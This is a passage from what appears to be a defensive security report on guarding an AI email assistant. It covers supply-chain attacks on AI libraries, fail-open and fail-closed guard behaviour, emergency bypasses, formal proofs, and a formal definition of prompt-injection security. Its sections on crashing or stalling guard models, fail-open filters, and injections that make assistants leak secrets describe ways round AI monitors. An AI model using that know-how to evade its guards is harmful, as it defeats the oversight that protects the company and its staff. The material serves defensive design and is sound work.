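Pinning a version name is enough only if nobody can change the code it refers to, and the Trivy attackers changed it. NixOS's *Activity log* therefore advises pinning add-ons to the full hash of the code instead of a tag. The hashes also have to cover indirect dependencies, because some people who got the malicious LiteLLM had never asked for LiteLLM. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed packages, records versions but not hashes.

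A matching hash proves that the file is the one somebody chose, but not that the choice was good. A company that pinned Guardrails AI 0.10.1 on the evening of May 11 would have kept reinstalling the malicious version for as long as it could get a copy. Pinning also preserves old flaws, such as the specification flaw in 0.5.9.

The company can pin its guard model in the same way, with a hash of the file that holds the model's parameters. A matching hash shows that the model has not changed since the company tested it, but the model could still have had a hidden weakness from the start.

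### Waiting before adopting a release

A *cooldown* is a setting that makes the installer ignore packages released within a set period, such as the last three days. PyPI recommends cooldowns because people usually discover malicious versions of popular packages quickly. The times for Trivy come from GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026). Telnyx is another Python package that the same attackers compromised in March.

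| Malicious release | How long it was exposed |
|---|---|
| Guardrails AI 0.10.1 | Identified within about 2 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Larger Trivy add-on | About 12 hours |

A three-day cooldown would have kept out the four packages with new version numbers. It might not have kept out the Trivy add-on, because the attackers put new code under old version names, which could have passed the cooldown as old releases. Checking the add-on's code against a known hash would have caught the change.

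Waiting only gives other people time to find a problem, so somebody has to install or examine the release early. A cooldown can still work if most companies adopt one, because researchers scan new uploads without waiting. But malicious code that stays inactive for a week would outlast a three-day wait. The table includes only attacks that somebody discovered, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

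### Signatures and threshold signing

A digital signature proves that someone with the supplier's private key approved that exact file. The customer's computer checks the signature with a matching public key. Since March, LiteLLM has signed its container images. If customers had required signatures on its PyPI packages, the March attackers would have needed the signing key as well as the publishing token. That would have helped only if LiteLLM had kept the key and the token in different places.

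A signature does not prove that the supplier meant to publish the file. In the October attack, LiteLLM's own release system signed the malicious version. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later and in November switched to *keyless* signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the build job instead of a stored key. Attackers then have no stored key to steal, but they can still sign malicious files if they hijack the build job.

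*Threshold signing* requires several people to approve a release, such as any two of three keyholders. Suppose that each key has an independent 2 per cent yearly risk of theft, like the engineers' tokens in the earlier invented example. Requiring two keys out of three then lowers the yearly risk of a forged release from 2 per cent to

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 per cent

The supplier can also lose one key and still publish. Requiring all three keys would reduce the risk of forgery much further, but losing one key would then stop every release, including urgent fixes.

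Two signatures prove that two keyholders approved the same file, but not that either of them examined it. If both sign whatever the build system gives them, an attacker who controls the build system gets both signatures. The keyholders can reduce this risk by each building the package from source on their own machine and signing only if the results match. This requires a *reproducible* build, in which the same source always produces an identical file.

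### Valid provenance on malicious packages

*Build provenance* is a signed record of which source code, build system and instructions produced a package. It can show that a package bypassed the project's normal build process. The March versions of LiteLLM did, so a customer who required a provenance record from the normal build would have rejected them.

Provenance records also help investigators. After attackers added malicious code to the Python package Ultralytics in 2024, investigators could tell from these records that the first malicious versions had come through the project's own build system, which narrowed the search. A second round used an old publishing token that nobody had cancelled (PyPI, 2024).

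On May 11, 2026, the day of the malicious Guardrails AI release, the same worm campaign hit TanStack, a set of popular tools for web developers. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Several reports said these packages carried valid provenance records at level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard for build security.

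SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the standard, confirms that the records were cryptographically valid and correctly named the project, build service and instructions, so a customer could not have distinguished them from normal ones. The attackers had got their code into TanStack's real release build and used that build's identity to publish. But SLSA rejects the claim that the build system met level 3.

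Provenance from npm, the package index that TanStack uses, reaches level 2. At that level, a hosted service makes and signs the record, so an outsider can't pass off a package from somewhere else as TanStack's. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing its signing keys. SLSA says these rules would have stopped this attack, because an earlier job had tampered with stored files that the release build later reused.

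SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but it admits the standard's limits in its post. Provenance records how a build ran, so even at level 3 it cannot show that the source code was harmless. Level 3 also doesn't cover the unsafe setting that first let the attackers in. Projects on GitHub can reach level 3 by using shared build instructions, but they must then trust whoever controls those instructions.

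In the TanStack case, both build jobs that published malicious packages failed, but only after the packages had gone out. SLSA recommends an alert whenever a failed job publishes something, which would have helped here. It also describes *rebuilders*, independent organisations that build packages from the same source on their own machines. A compromised build system can't affect the rebuilder's copy, though malicious source code would affect both.

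### Fewer packages in fewer places

A compromised package can't directly harm a system that doesn't have it installed. As part of the May campaign, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. This didn't affect LiteLLM, which calls Mistral's service directly over the web and never loads that package.

The earlier formula for the number of trusted parts also applies to packages. If each package carried a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, an invented figure, the total yearly risk would be 5.4 per cent with 55 packages and 1 per cent with ten.

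According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.22.0 of NeMo Guardrails no longer installs LangChain, a large toolkit for building AI applications, by default. A small built-in client connects to services that follow OpenAI's format, though several other services still need LangChain. NVIDIA now has to maintain this client itself, and its own code can have flaws too. Replacing a large package makes sense when the replacement is short, but it would be a poor idea for cryptography.

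The damage a malicious package can do also depends on where it runs. The company keeps its large AI libraries in the guard model's process, which has no keys, files or network connection. If Guardrails AI 0.10.1 had run there, it could have approved every message the guard model was supposed to judge, but it couldn't have fetched its second program or sent anything out. The policy engine and the enforcement point load only a few small packages, and the company reviews each one.

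An installer may run code before the sandbox exists. The company therefore installs packages on a disposable machine that holds no secrets, then copies the finished files to the server.

### Validators as data

Many validators don't need to be programs. PyPI lists Guardrails AI validators that check whether a text consists of exactly two words, is all in capitals or is a valid web address. A fixed program could perform all of these from a short file of settings:

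```
check: word_count     minimum: 2     maximum: 2
check: letter_case    allowed: upper
```

The program that reads this settings file has no code for opening other files or connecting to a server, so whoever writes the settings can't make it do either. This guarantee fails if the program runs any part of the file as code, which was the mistake behind the 2024 specification flaw.

Other checks need more than settings. A validator for database queries needs a parser, and a jailbreak detector usually needs a model. Some older file formats for model parameters can run code when a program loads the file. Newer formats avoid this by storing only numbers, but someone could still have trained the model to let certain attacks through.

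Rules loaded as data can still be wrong. A malicious settings file could set the maximum word count so high that the check never refuses anything. The company therefore keeps these files with its other rules, where any change needs two administrators.

### Parsers in a sandbox

In the company's sandbox, the framework starts a fresh process for each attachment. It removes the process's access to the network, files and keys, and limits its memory and running time, before giving it the attachment. The process returns plain text up to a fixed length, and the framework then shuts it down so that one attachment cannot affect how the next is read.

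A sandbox would have limited the damage from both of the 2024 flaws in Guardrails AI's specification format. Code hidden in a specification would have run in a process that held no sensitive data and couldn't send anything out, and a specification written to retrieve internal files would have had none to retrieve.

But a sandbox can't guarantee that the parser's output is accurate. A hijacked attachment parser can invent text that may mislead the assistant, though the policy engine still applies the mail rules to whatever the assistant proposes. The danger is greater for specifications, because a hijacked parser could return weaker rules than the file contains. The company therefore parses each specification once, has an administrator review the result, and lets the server load only the reviewed copy. The sandbox depends on the operating system's kernel, which was already on the company's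 list.

### How fast to update

Most of these precautions delay updates, which is dangerous when an update fixes a flaw attackers already know about. PyPI acknowledges this conflict. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. An attacker who gets a malicious release accepted as a security fix would therefore avoid the wait.

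A company can compare the two risks. Let *m* be the chance that a release is malicious and that somebody discovers this during the wait, and let *e* be the chance that an attacker exploits the old flaw during the same period. If a malicious release would do *k* times as much damage as an attack on the old flaw, waiting is better when

*m* × *k* > *e*

If *m* is 1 in 1,000 and *k* is 5, the company should wait unless the chance of an attack on the old flaw during those three days is above 0.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and *m* is especially hard to estimate. Guardrails AI has had one malicious release out of about a hundred, but the typical rate must be far lower, because most projects have never had one.

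The comparison is still useful because *e* varies so much between flaws. The 2024 flaw in Guardrails AI posed almost no risk to a company that writes its own specifications, so such a company could have waited to see whether the fix was safe. But if any stranger can exploit a flaw in the attachment parser by sending an email, three days may be far too long to wait.

Disabling a flawed component is sometimes faster than installing new code. The official records never listed a fixed version for the hub flaw, but a company could stop using the hub the same day. An administrator who learns of a flaw in the parser for one type of attachment can refuse that type until a fix has passed its checks. This adds no new code to the TCB, though employees lose a feature for a few days.

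Rule updates can follow a different schedule from code updates. A rule that only adds refusals can take effect within minutes, but it can still block all legitimate mail by mistake. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed how much damage a faulty update of detection data can do. So the company tries each new rule on a single server first.

When new code is urgent, the company installs it on a test server with fake keys and sample mail. An administrator watches the server's network connections for an hour or two and reads what changed since the previous version. The 15 added lines in Guardrails AI 0.10.1 would have been easy to spot, since a library of text checks has no obvious reason to download and run another program. A more careful attacker would hide the change in a large release, and an hour of testing would probably miss it.

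The company also has to be able to return to an earlier version of a package. In May, Guardrails AI's users needed to go back to 0.10.0, and an updater that accepts only newer versions would have prevented this. But if an updater accepts any old version, an attacker could use it to bring back a known flaw. So the company keeps a short list of approved hashes that includes the previous version of each package, and removes a version once someone finds a serious flaw in it.

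## What happens when the guard crashes, slows down or gives no answer

Even a legitimate update can crash the policy engine, and a busy server can make the guard model too slow to answer in time. In both cases, the enforcement point must handle a message without a verdict. The framework *fails open* if the enforcement point sends the message anyway, and *fails closed* if it holds or drops the message.

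### What each choice gives an attacker

Failing open looks almost harmless as long as failures are accidents. Suppose a guard misses 10 per cent of attacks and gives no answer to 0.1 per cent of requests (both figures are invented). An attack then gets through with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 10.09 per cent

so the outages add less than a tenth of a percentage point. But this assumes that the attacker can't influence when the guard fails. An attacker who can crash it at will gets through every time, however good the guard is when it works.

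If the guard fails closed, the same attacker can't get a forbidden message out but can stop the company's mail, perhaps hoping an administrator will switch the guard off.

The company can make a different choice for each component. When the guard model gives no answer, the policy engine still applies its rules, and the company loses only the ban on abusive language and the second check for fraud. If the policy engine gives no answer, nothing enforces the mail rules. The right choice also depends on the action. The company now routes deletions on the shared drive through the framework too. The file server accepts them only from the enforcement point, so the file-editing tool stays off the list of trusted parts.

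| Failure | Reading a file or email | Sending an email | Deleting a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine crashes | Allow, marked "secret" | Hold until it restarts | Refuse |
| Guard model times out | Allow | Send standard sentences, hold free text | Follow the fixed rules |
| Guard model returns a malformed verdict | Allow | Refuse and alert an administrator | Follow the fixed rules |
| Rules are missing or unreadable | Allow, marked "secret" | Hold until someone restores them | Refuse |
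| Log is full | Allow | Hold once the reserve space runs out | Refuse |

While the engine or the rules are unavailable, the assistant can keep reading, because reading sends nothing out by itself. The framework marks everything the assistant reads during that time as "secret", and rule 6 then keeps that material from outsiders for the rest of the task. Opening a web page counts as sending, since a web address can carry data out.

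A held message waits in a queue that the employee can see, and the engine applies the current rules before releasing it. An employee who can't wait can write the email in an ordinary mail program.

A malformed verdict is more suspicious than a timeout, which is usually an accident. The guard model's process should return one of two words, so anything else means a fault or tampering, and a retry would give an attacker another attempt. If the rules are missing, the framework doesn't use an old copy, because it might still include a contact that an administrator removed that morning. An attacker could also fill the log, either to act unrecorded or to stop the mail, so the company limits how much each assistant can add per hour and keeps some space in reserve.

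All these defaults depend on one line of code in the enforcement point, which sends a message only if it has received an explicit "allow" for that exact message.

### What current products do

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, passes prompts and answers through a set of classifiers. This filter fails open, meaning that a request still completes, without filtering, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as it stood in April 2026. The reply has status code 200, the usual web code for success, the same as an answer that passed the filter. The only sign that filtering failed is an error object inside the reply, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

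Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An application can fail closed by discarding any reply that contains it, but one that checks only the status code will show users unfiltered text.

Google's equivalent, Model Armor, screens prompts and answers for its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (as of October 2026), the platform skips the screening and continues with the request if Model Armor isn't offered in the region, is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. If the template that defines the filters is missing, the request fails instead.

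Google's standard command for protecting a whole project turns on a mode that only inspects traffic, so even a working guard blocks nothing until an administrator changes the setting. This integration also doesn't screen uploaded documents, such as PDFs.

*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, warns that an unblocked answer doesn't prove that the screening ran. It recommends switching on Google's logs and counting skipped checks separately from clean results.

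The gateway LiteLLM can also call Model Armor, and by default it fails closed. According to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, network, quota and template errors stop the request unless an administrator sets `fail_on_error: false`. A document above Model Armor's 4 MB limit also stops the request. Because the same Google filter fails open in one product and closed in another, a buyer has to ask about the software that calls the filter as well as the filter itself.

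The cloud providers' choice to fail open is understandable for chatbots. If a filter that serves thousands of customers failed closed, an outage would stop all their applications at once, while a few unfiltered answers may do little damage. Failing open is much less suitable for agents, because an unchecked action may be impossible to undo.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A guard can also fail by crashing the machine it protects. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Falcon, its protective software for business computers, and millions of Windows machines crashed.

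The file was configuration data containing detection rules, which a program inside Falcon, the interpreter, compared with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields although Falcon's code supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed, because the test rules and the first real ones accepted anything in the 21st field, so the interpreter never looked for a value there. One of the rules sent on July 19 required a specific value there, so the interpreter read past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed.

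Another program, the validator, checked each file before release. It approved the file because it assumed the interpreter would receive 21 values. This resembles the mismatch between a guard and a shell that read the same command differently.

Detection rules got less testing than code because CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. As CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes, new versions of the code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. New rules went straight from the validator to customers. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule in March, and four earlier rules of that type had worked, so it trusted the validator with the next two.

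The interpreter's location made the fault much worse. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, where it can see and block every new program and changed file. It also loads early, before most malware can start. When an ordinary program reads invalid memory, Windows closes that program, but when kernel code does so, the whole machine stops. More than 8 million machines went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

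CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which was too late for machines that could no longer start properly. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to repair each computer by hand unless they could automate the work. By July 29, about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services, and Eric Geller of Cybersecurity Dive puts the damage in the billions of dollars. Falcon failed closed far too widely, because it stopped work it had no reason to check.

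### What has changed since

CrowdStrike corrected the miscount and made the interpreter check the length of its list before reading from it. The company now tests every field with specific values. New rules go first to a small trial group, the *canary*, and then to larger and larger groups, or *rings*, with a pause after each to look for problems. Customers can choose when and where to install the rules.

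If the first ring had contained 1 per cent of the affected machines, and the crashes there had halted the release, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging works well against a fault that crashes machines within minutes, but a fault that appears only at the end of the month could pass through every ring.

Other vendors have made similar commitments. SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that members of Microsoft's programme for antivirus makers commit to releasing updates gradually, using deployment rings and monitoring, and to testing their incident response.

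Microsoft also set out to move security products out of the kernel. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for July 2025 in which some vendors could start building products that run like ordinary programs. The finished version, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Windows now notifies a security product about activity involving files, programs and settings, and the product can block that activity without kernel code of its own. Windows also has recovery mechanisms to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up.

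Few customers benefit yet. Bitdefender and Sophos plan their first products on the platform for the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview of Microsoft's Defender should follow in early 2027, and products from four other vendors should arrive in the first half of that year. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel protection, so Falcon will apparently keep a kernel driver.

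Moving a guard out of the kernel limits the damage a crash can do, but somebody still has to decide whether programs run unchecked or wait while the guard restarts. The recovery mechanism also needs protection. If it starts Windows without the faulty guard, an attacker who can trigger recovery can turn the guard off.

### A fixed limit on time and work

A check that every action must pass needs a fixed limit on how long it takes and how much work it does. The company's policy engine meets this easily, because its rules compare a few fields and contain no loops. The guard model is harder to limit, because a language model's running time grows with the amount of text it reads and writes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that when guard models reason at length, attackers can make them run many times slower.

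The company gives its guard model two seconds to check each message. If 999 in 1,000 ordinary checks finish in time, accidental timeouts delay one message in 1,000. An assistant may propose at most ten messages per task, so one task can occupy the guard model for at most 20 seconds. The company doesn't allow retries after a timeout, because they would double that maximum to 40 seconds and add work when the server was already overloaded.

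When the guard has a time limit, a slow answer counts as no answer. An attacker who can delay the guard can still cause timeouts, and their effect depends on the fallback.

Some products avoid the delay by releasing text before the guard has finished checking it. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described a preview option that showed a model's answer to the user immediately and flagged any problem up to about 1,000 characters later. A chatbot can at least stop mid-answer and remove what it has shown, but an email server can't recall a message that has reached another company.

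### What to do when the guard model does not answer

The fallback has to be simple enough to work when other parts are failing. When the company's guard model times out, the policy engine sends only messages that consist of a standard sentence and an attachment the rules allow. An attacker who causes the timeout therefore can't get free text past the guard, and routine replies still go out.

A framework whose guard has two stages could also keep the first stage's verdict if the second stage didn't answer. In Claude Code's classifier, for example, the fast first stage is stricter alone than the two stages are together, so an attacker who stalled the second stage would cause more false refusals but wouldn't get more dangerous actions approved. The first stage would need its own server, or the same overload could stop both.

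Giving each assistant its own share of the guard server's capacity prevents one hijacked assistant from blocking the others. Suppose the server can run 20 checks at once. Without a limit, one assistant can fill it by proposing 20 messages at once. If each assistant can have only one check running at a time, a hijacked one takes up at most 5 per cent of the capacity. This doesn't help against an attacker who emails the whole staff and hijacks 20 assistants, so the company still needs the fallback rule.

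Limits can also depend on how much damage an action could do. A message to a colleague should go out within seconds, but one to a supplier can usually wait a few minutes. If the guard model misses its two-second limit on outside mail, the company runs one longer check in a background queue, with its own time limit. The company also caps deletions at 20 files per task.

Making an action reversible limits the harm from a wrong decision. When the assistant deletes a file, the file server moves it to a folder that the assistant can't open and keeps it there for 30 days. An employee can undo a mistaken deletion with a few clicks. Briefly delaying mail to outside addresses gives the employee a chance to cancel it, but no design can reverse a leak once the mail is sent.

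The company already tries new rules on one server before the rest, and it now adds a stage with a single department. An update with a valid signature can still crash the guard. At each stage, a program checks for crashes, timeouts and a sudden rise in refusals, and restores the previous rules if it finds any. It also submits a few test messages that the framework should refuse, because a bad rule that allows everything causes no crash.

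### An emergency override

The framework will eventually delay something urgent, and people under pressure will look for a way around it. The company therefore sets up two overrides in advance.

Any employee can press a *stop switch*, which pauses the assistant while staff write their own email. The switch can only restrict the assistant, so it needs little protection. An attacker who gets hold of it can waste people's time but can't send anything.

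The *bypass* is more dangerous, because it lets mail out without the guard model's approval. Two administrators have to agree to it, each using a physical security key. In the October attack on LiteLLM, a single stolen token was enough to switch off a protection. The administrators authorize the bypass on the separate internal site where they change the rules, which doesn't share a server with the framework and so should still work when the framework is down.

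The bypass removes only the guard model's veto. The policy engine, the enforcement point and the key holder's hourly limit on tokens still apply. The bypass expires after an hour, every administrator receives a notice, and the log records who approved it. Because it is a temporary configuration change, it adds nothing to the company's list of nine trusted parts. The policy engine has no bypass, so if it fails, staff use their ordinary mail program until it is running again.

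Twice a year, the company stops the guard model on a test server without warning the administrators. It measures how long they take to open the bypass and checks that the bypass closes by itself. It then stops the policy engine and confirms that no mail leaves.

An attacker may cause an outage so that someone opens the bypass. The bypass therefore limits each assistant to five outside messages an hour, and the employee has to approve each one, whether or not it has an attachment. The attacker could still get a fraudulent message past a tired employee, but couldn't use the bypass to send a confidential file or write to a stranger.

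## Proving and testing the part that remains

Several of the company's nine trusted parts are programs short enough to check thoroughly. Testing runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof covers every input, as long as its assumptions hold. Both become harder as a program grows.

### What size does to tests and proofs

The company's mail rules depend on five facts. The recipient may be a colleague, a known contact, another outsider, or missing from the address book. The attachment may be absent, unrecorded, unlabelled or confidential. The other three facts are whether the message carries a "secret" mark, whether the employee has approved it, and whether the task has any consent requests left. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 combinations, and a computer can try them all in under a second.

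The guard model reads free text, so it cannot be tested on every possible input. There are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 characters, even using only lower-case letters and spaces. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and an attacker can search the rest for a failure.

Much of the framework's code falls between these two cases. The code that looks up a file's label has to work for any number of files in any arrangement of folders, so no finite set of tests can cover every case. A proof can, just as algebra shows that (*a* + *b*)² equals *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² without trying every number. Engineers write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the code must do, and then use a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, to check each step of the proof that the code meets it.

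The usual measure of how much work a formal proof takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers completed their proof in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and 435 lines of code per person-year.

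At that rate, proving the 1,236 lines in AEGIS, the gateway that Xie and colleagues built, would take about three person-years. Proving the 10,434 lines in the gateway they compared it with would take 24 person-years. The real gap would probably be wider, because the parts of a large program can affect one another in more ways.

### How Amazon checks its policy engine

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. An application sends Cedar's engine a request that names a user, an action and a resource, and the engine returns allow or deny. In Amazon's AgentCore service for agents, a gateway checks each tool call against Cedar policies before the call reaches the tool. Cedar's designers deliberately limited the language so that software can translate any policy exactly into logic and analyse it, according to *Cedar* (2024).

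*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers check the engine. They first write a *formal model*, a short working version of the engine in Lean that serves as its specification and contains no machine learning. They prove properties of this model. Then they write the engine that customers use in Rust, which more programmers know and which has more libraries. They compare the two on millions of random inputs.

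The developers proved these properties:

- if any rule forbids a request, the engine denies it;
- the engine allows a request only if some rule permits it, and otherwise denies it (the paper counts this as two properties);
- the order of the rules, and any duplicates among them, make no difference;
- when the engine saves time by looking only at the rules relevant to a request, it reaches the same decision as it would with all of them;
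- if Cedar's validator, which checks policies before use, accepts a policy, that policy never causes a type error, such as a reference to a field that doesn't exist;
- every function eventually finishes.

The property about the validator matters because the engine ignores any rule that causes an error. If a prohibition contains a misspelled field name, the engine ignores the prohibition and nobody notices, whereas the same mistake in a permission makes the engine refuse some legitimate requests, and people complain. The validator catches the mistake before the rule takes effect, as long as requests have the format the policy's author declared.

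| Component | Formal model (lines) | Proofs (lines) | Rust code (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that evaluates rules and decides | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Sets and maps used by the formal model | 244 | 681 | none |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The code that makes the decisions needed only 347 lines of proof. Most of the work went into the validator.

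For the random tests, a program generates a data format, then data that fits it, then policies and requests that refer to the data. Without these steps, the engine would immediately reject nearly all the inputs as nonsense. Amazon runs each test for six hours a day.

Writing the proofs exposed four faults in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. The random tests found 21 more, ten by comparing the Rust code with the formal model and eleven by testing the Rust code directly, for example by printing a policy and checking that the parser reads it back unchanged. In one case, the Rust code accepted internet addresses containing octal (base-8) numbers, which the formal model rejected. In another, the formal model rejected a valid address, so the comparison can also find errors in the model.

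Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that the random tests missed. Three needed inputs too rare for the generator to produce, three needed malformed inputs that it never produced, and three were in functions that nobody had tested. The most worrying fault could change a verdict. It was in the Rust code for `in`, the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group. The proofs cover only the formal model, so they could not rule this out. With Cedar, the company would get a proved design and a well-tested program that follows it.

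Cedar's tools can also compare two sets of rules by translating both into logic and searching for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If the company used this before each rule change, its two administrators could see an example of a message that the old rules block but the new ones would let out. They would still have to decide whether that message should go out.

### Proofs written by AI

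People wrote the seL4 proof by hand, but AI models can now do much of this work. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models well because a wrong proof does no harm. A small program called the proof checker rejects it, and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries are all in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions.

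The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check programmers write into their own code). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives the length of the proofs as a billion lines.

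A proof like this would be worth having for the company's attachment parser, because a single memory error in a parser was enough to expose the pictures on Samsung phones. But it would not show that the parser or the policy engine does its job correctly. A parser that turned every attachment into the same word would never crash, and neither would a policy engine that allowed every message. The proofs also cover only the functions that the test programs call, and they apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use.

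Other projects cover more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the processor design used in most servers. As in Anthropic's project, the proof is about the compiled code, so the compiler is outside the TCB and a bug in it can't invalidate the result.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved much richer properties of the encryption library used by the messaging app Signal, as compiled for Arm processors. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 unproved lines that specify the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

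### Whether cheap proof makes a small core less important

If AI can prove a large program correct as easily as a small one, the effort of proof is no longer a good reason to keep the core small. The seL4 figures already look out of date as a guide to how much work a proof requires. But somebody still has to check that the specification is right, and the Signal project has 26,000 trusted lines, three times as many as in all of seL4's code.

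A proof checker can't help with this, and AI models make easily overlooked mistakes in specifications. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked a model to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In a study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of the graduate-level mathematical statements an AI agent wrote, but only 60.5 per cent matched the original meaning. The company could have the same problem if it proved that no confidential file ever leaves but assumed, without noticing, that every file has a correct label.

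The length of a core's specification therefore becomes a better measure of its size than the length of its code. A compression library may have tens of thousands of lines, but its main requirement fits in one sentence: unpacking a packed file gives back the original. The company's mail rules are nearly as easy to state. Nobody can write a specification for recognising a fraudulent email, so the guard model would be a bad part to trust however easy proofs became.

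On balance, making proofs easier to produce strengthens the case for a small core. Few companies could have spent three person-years proving a thousand lines of code correct, but many could soon have an AI model write the proof and a few engineers read the specification. Leaving code unproved is also becoming more dangerous because, as Anthropic points out, AI can now easily find and exploit bugs.

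### A definition of security against prompt injection

A proof that the policy engine follows its rules doesn't show that the rules stop prompt injections. Proving that requires a definition of what stopping one means. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a definition precise enough for the proof assistant Isabelle to check proofs about it. Claude Code wrote the proofs, which come to about 31,600 lines including the definitions, and Dongol checked that the definitions and theorems in the paper match those in Isabelle.

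The definition applies to agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. The attacker writes the untrusted text and also chooses which passages the agent's model obeys and when. A result that holds for all these choices doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections.

A *monitor* in this framework consists of a starting state and two functions. One function takes the current state, a tool and its arguments, and returns "allowed" or "denied" along with a new state. The other updates the state after events such as reading an email. The company's policy engine fits this description if its state includes the taint marks and the number of consent requests so far.

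A rule that attackers may learn nothing private would be too strict, since an assistant that sends a supplier the delivery schedule reveals company data on purpose. Dongol instead compares the real agent with a *reference agent*, which has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. Take any two values that a piece of private data might have, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The real agent is *secure relative to the reference* if the following holds for every such pair:

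if some untrusted text lets the attacker tell *s*₁ from *s*₂ by watching the real agent, then some untrusted text, possibly a different one, lets the attacker tell them apart by watching the reference.

Suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar is not a leak under this definition, because an ordinary meeting request would have done the same. It would be a leak if the injection also made the assistant send a password-reset code, because no email could make the reference agent send that code.

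Dongol tested the definition on 25 small designs. Ten were secure, nine leaked, and whether the other six were secure depended on conditions such as what the attacker can see. The table shows some of the results.

| Design | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent loses its sending tool before it reads untrusted text | Secure |
| It loses the tool only after reading untrusted text | Leaks |
| The user approves one use of the sending tool | Leaks, because an injection can use the approval first |
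| The user approves one exact message | Secure, except that timing can reveal something |
| The agent may send one message and sends it before reading untrusted text | Secure |
| The agent may send one message and hasn't sent it when it reads untrusted text | Leaks |
| The framework marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model respects the marking |
| Two models, as in CaMeL, but without tags on the data | Leaks |
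| Two models with tags | Secure, but it also refuses the honest reply, and it can leak if the attacker sees refused requests |

These designs are test cases, much simpler than real products, and some of the "secure" verdicts cover only one particular attack. The most general result is the *fence theorem*. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the agent is secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection.

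The company can't use such a fence, because its assistant has to read the supplier's email before it answers. The company's consent window is closer to the approval of one exact message, since the employee approves a particular recipient, file and text. But the company can't claim Dongol's result for its own design, because its assistant chooses the file after reading the email, and the framework doesn't cover agents that choose their actions as they go.

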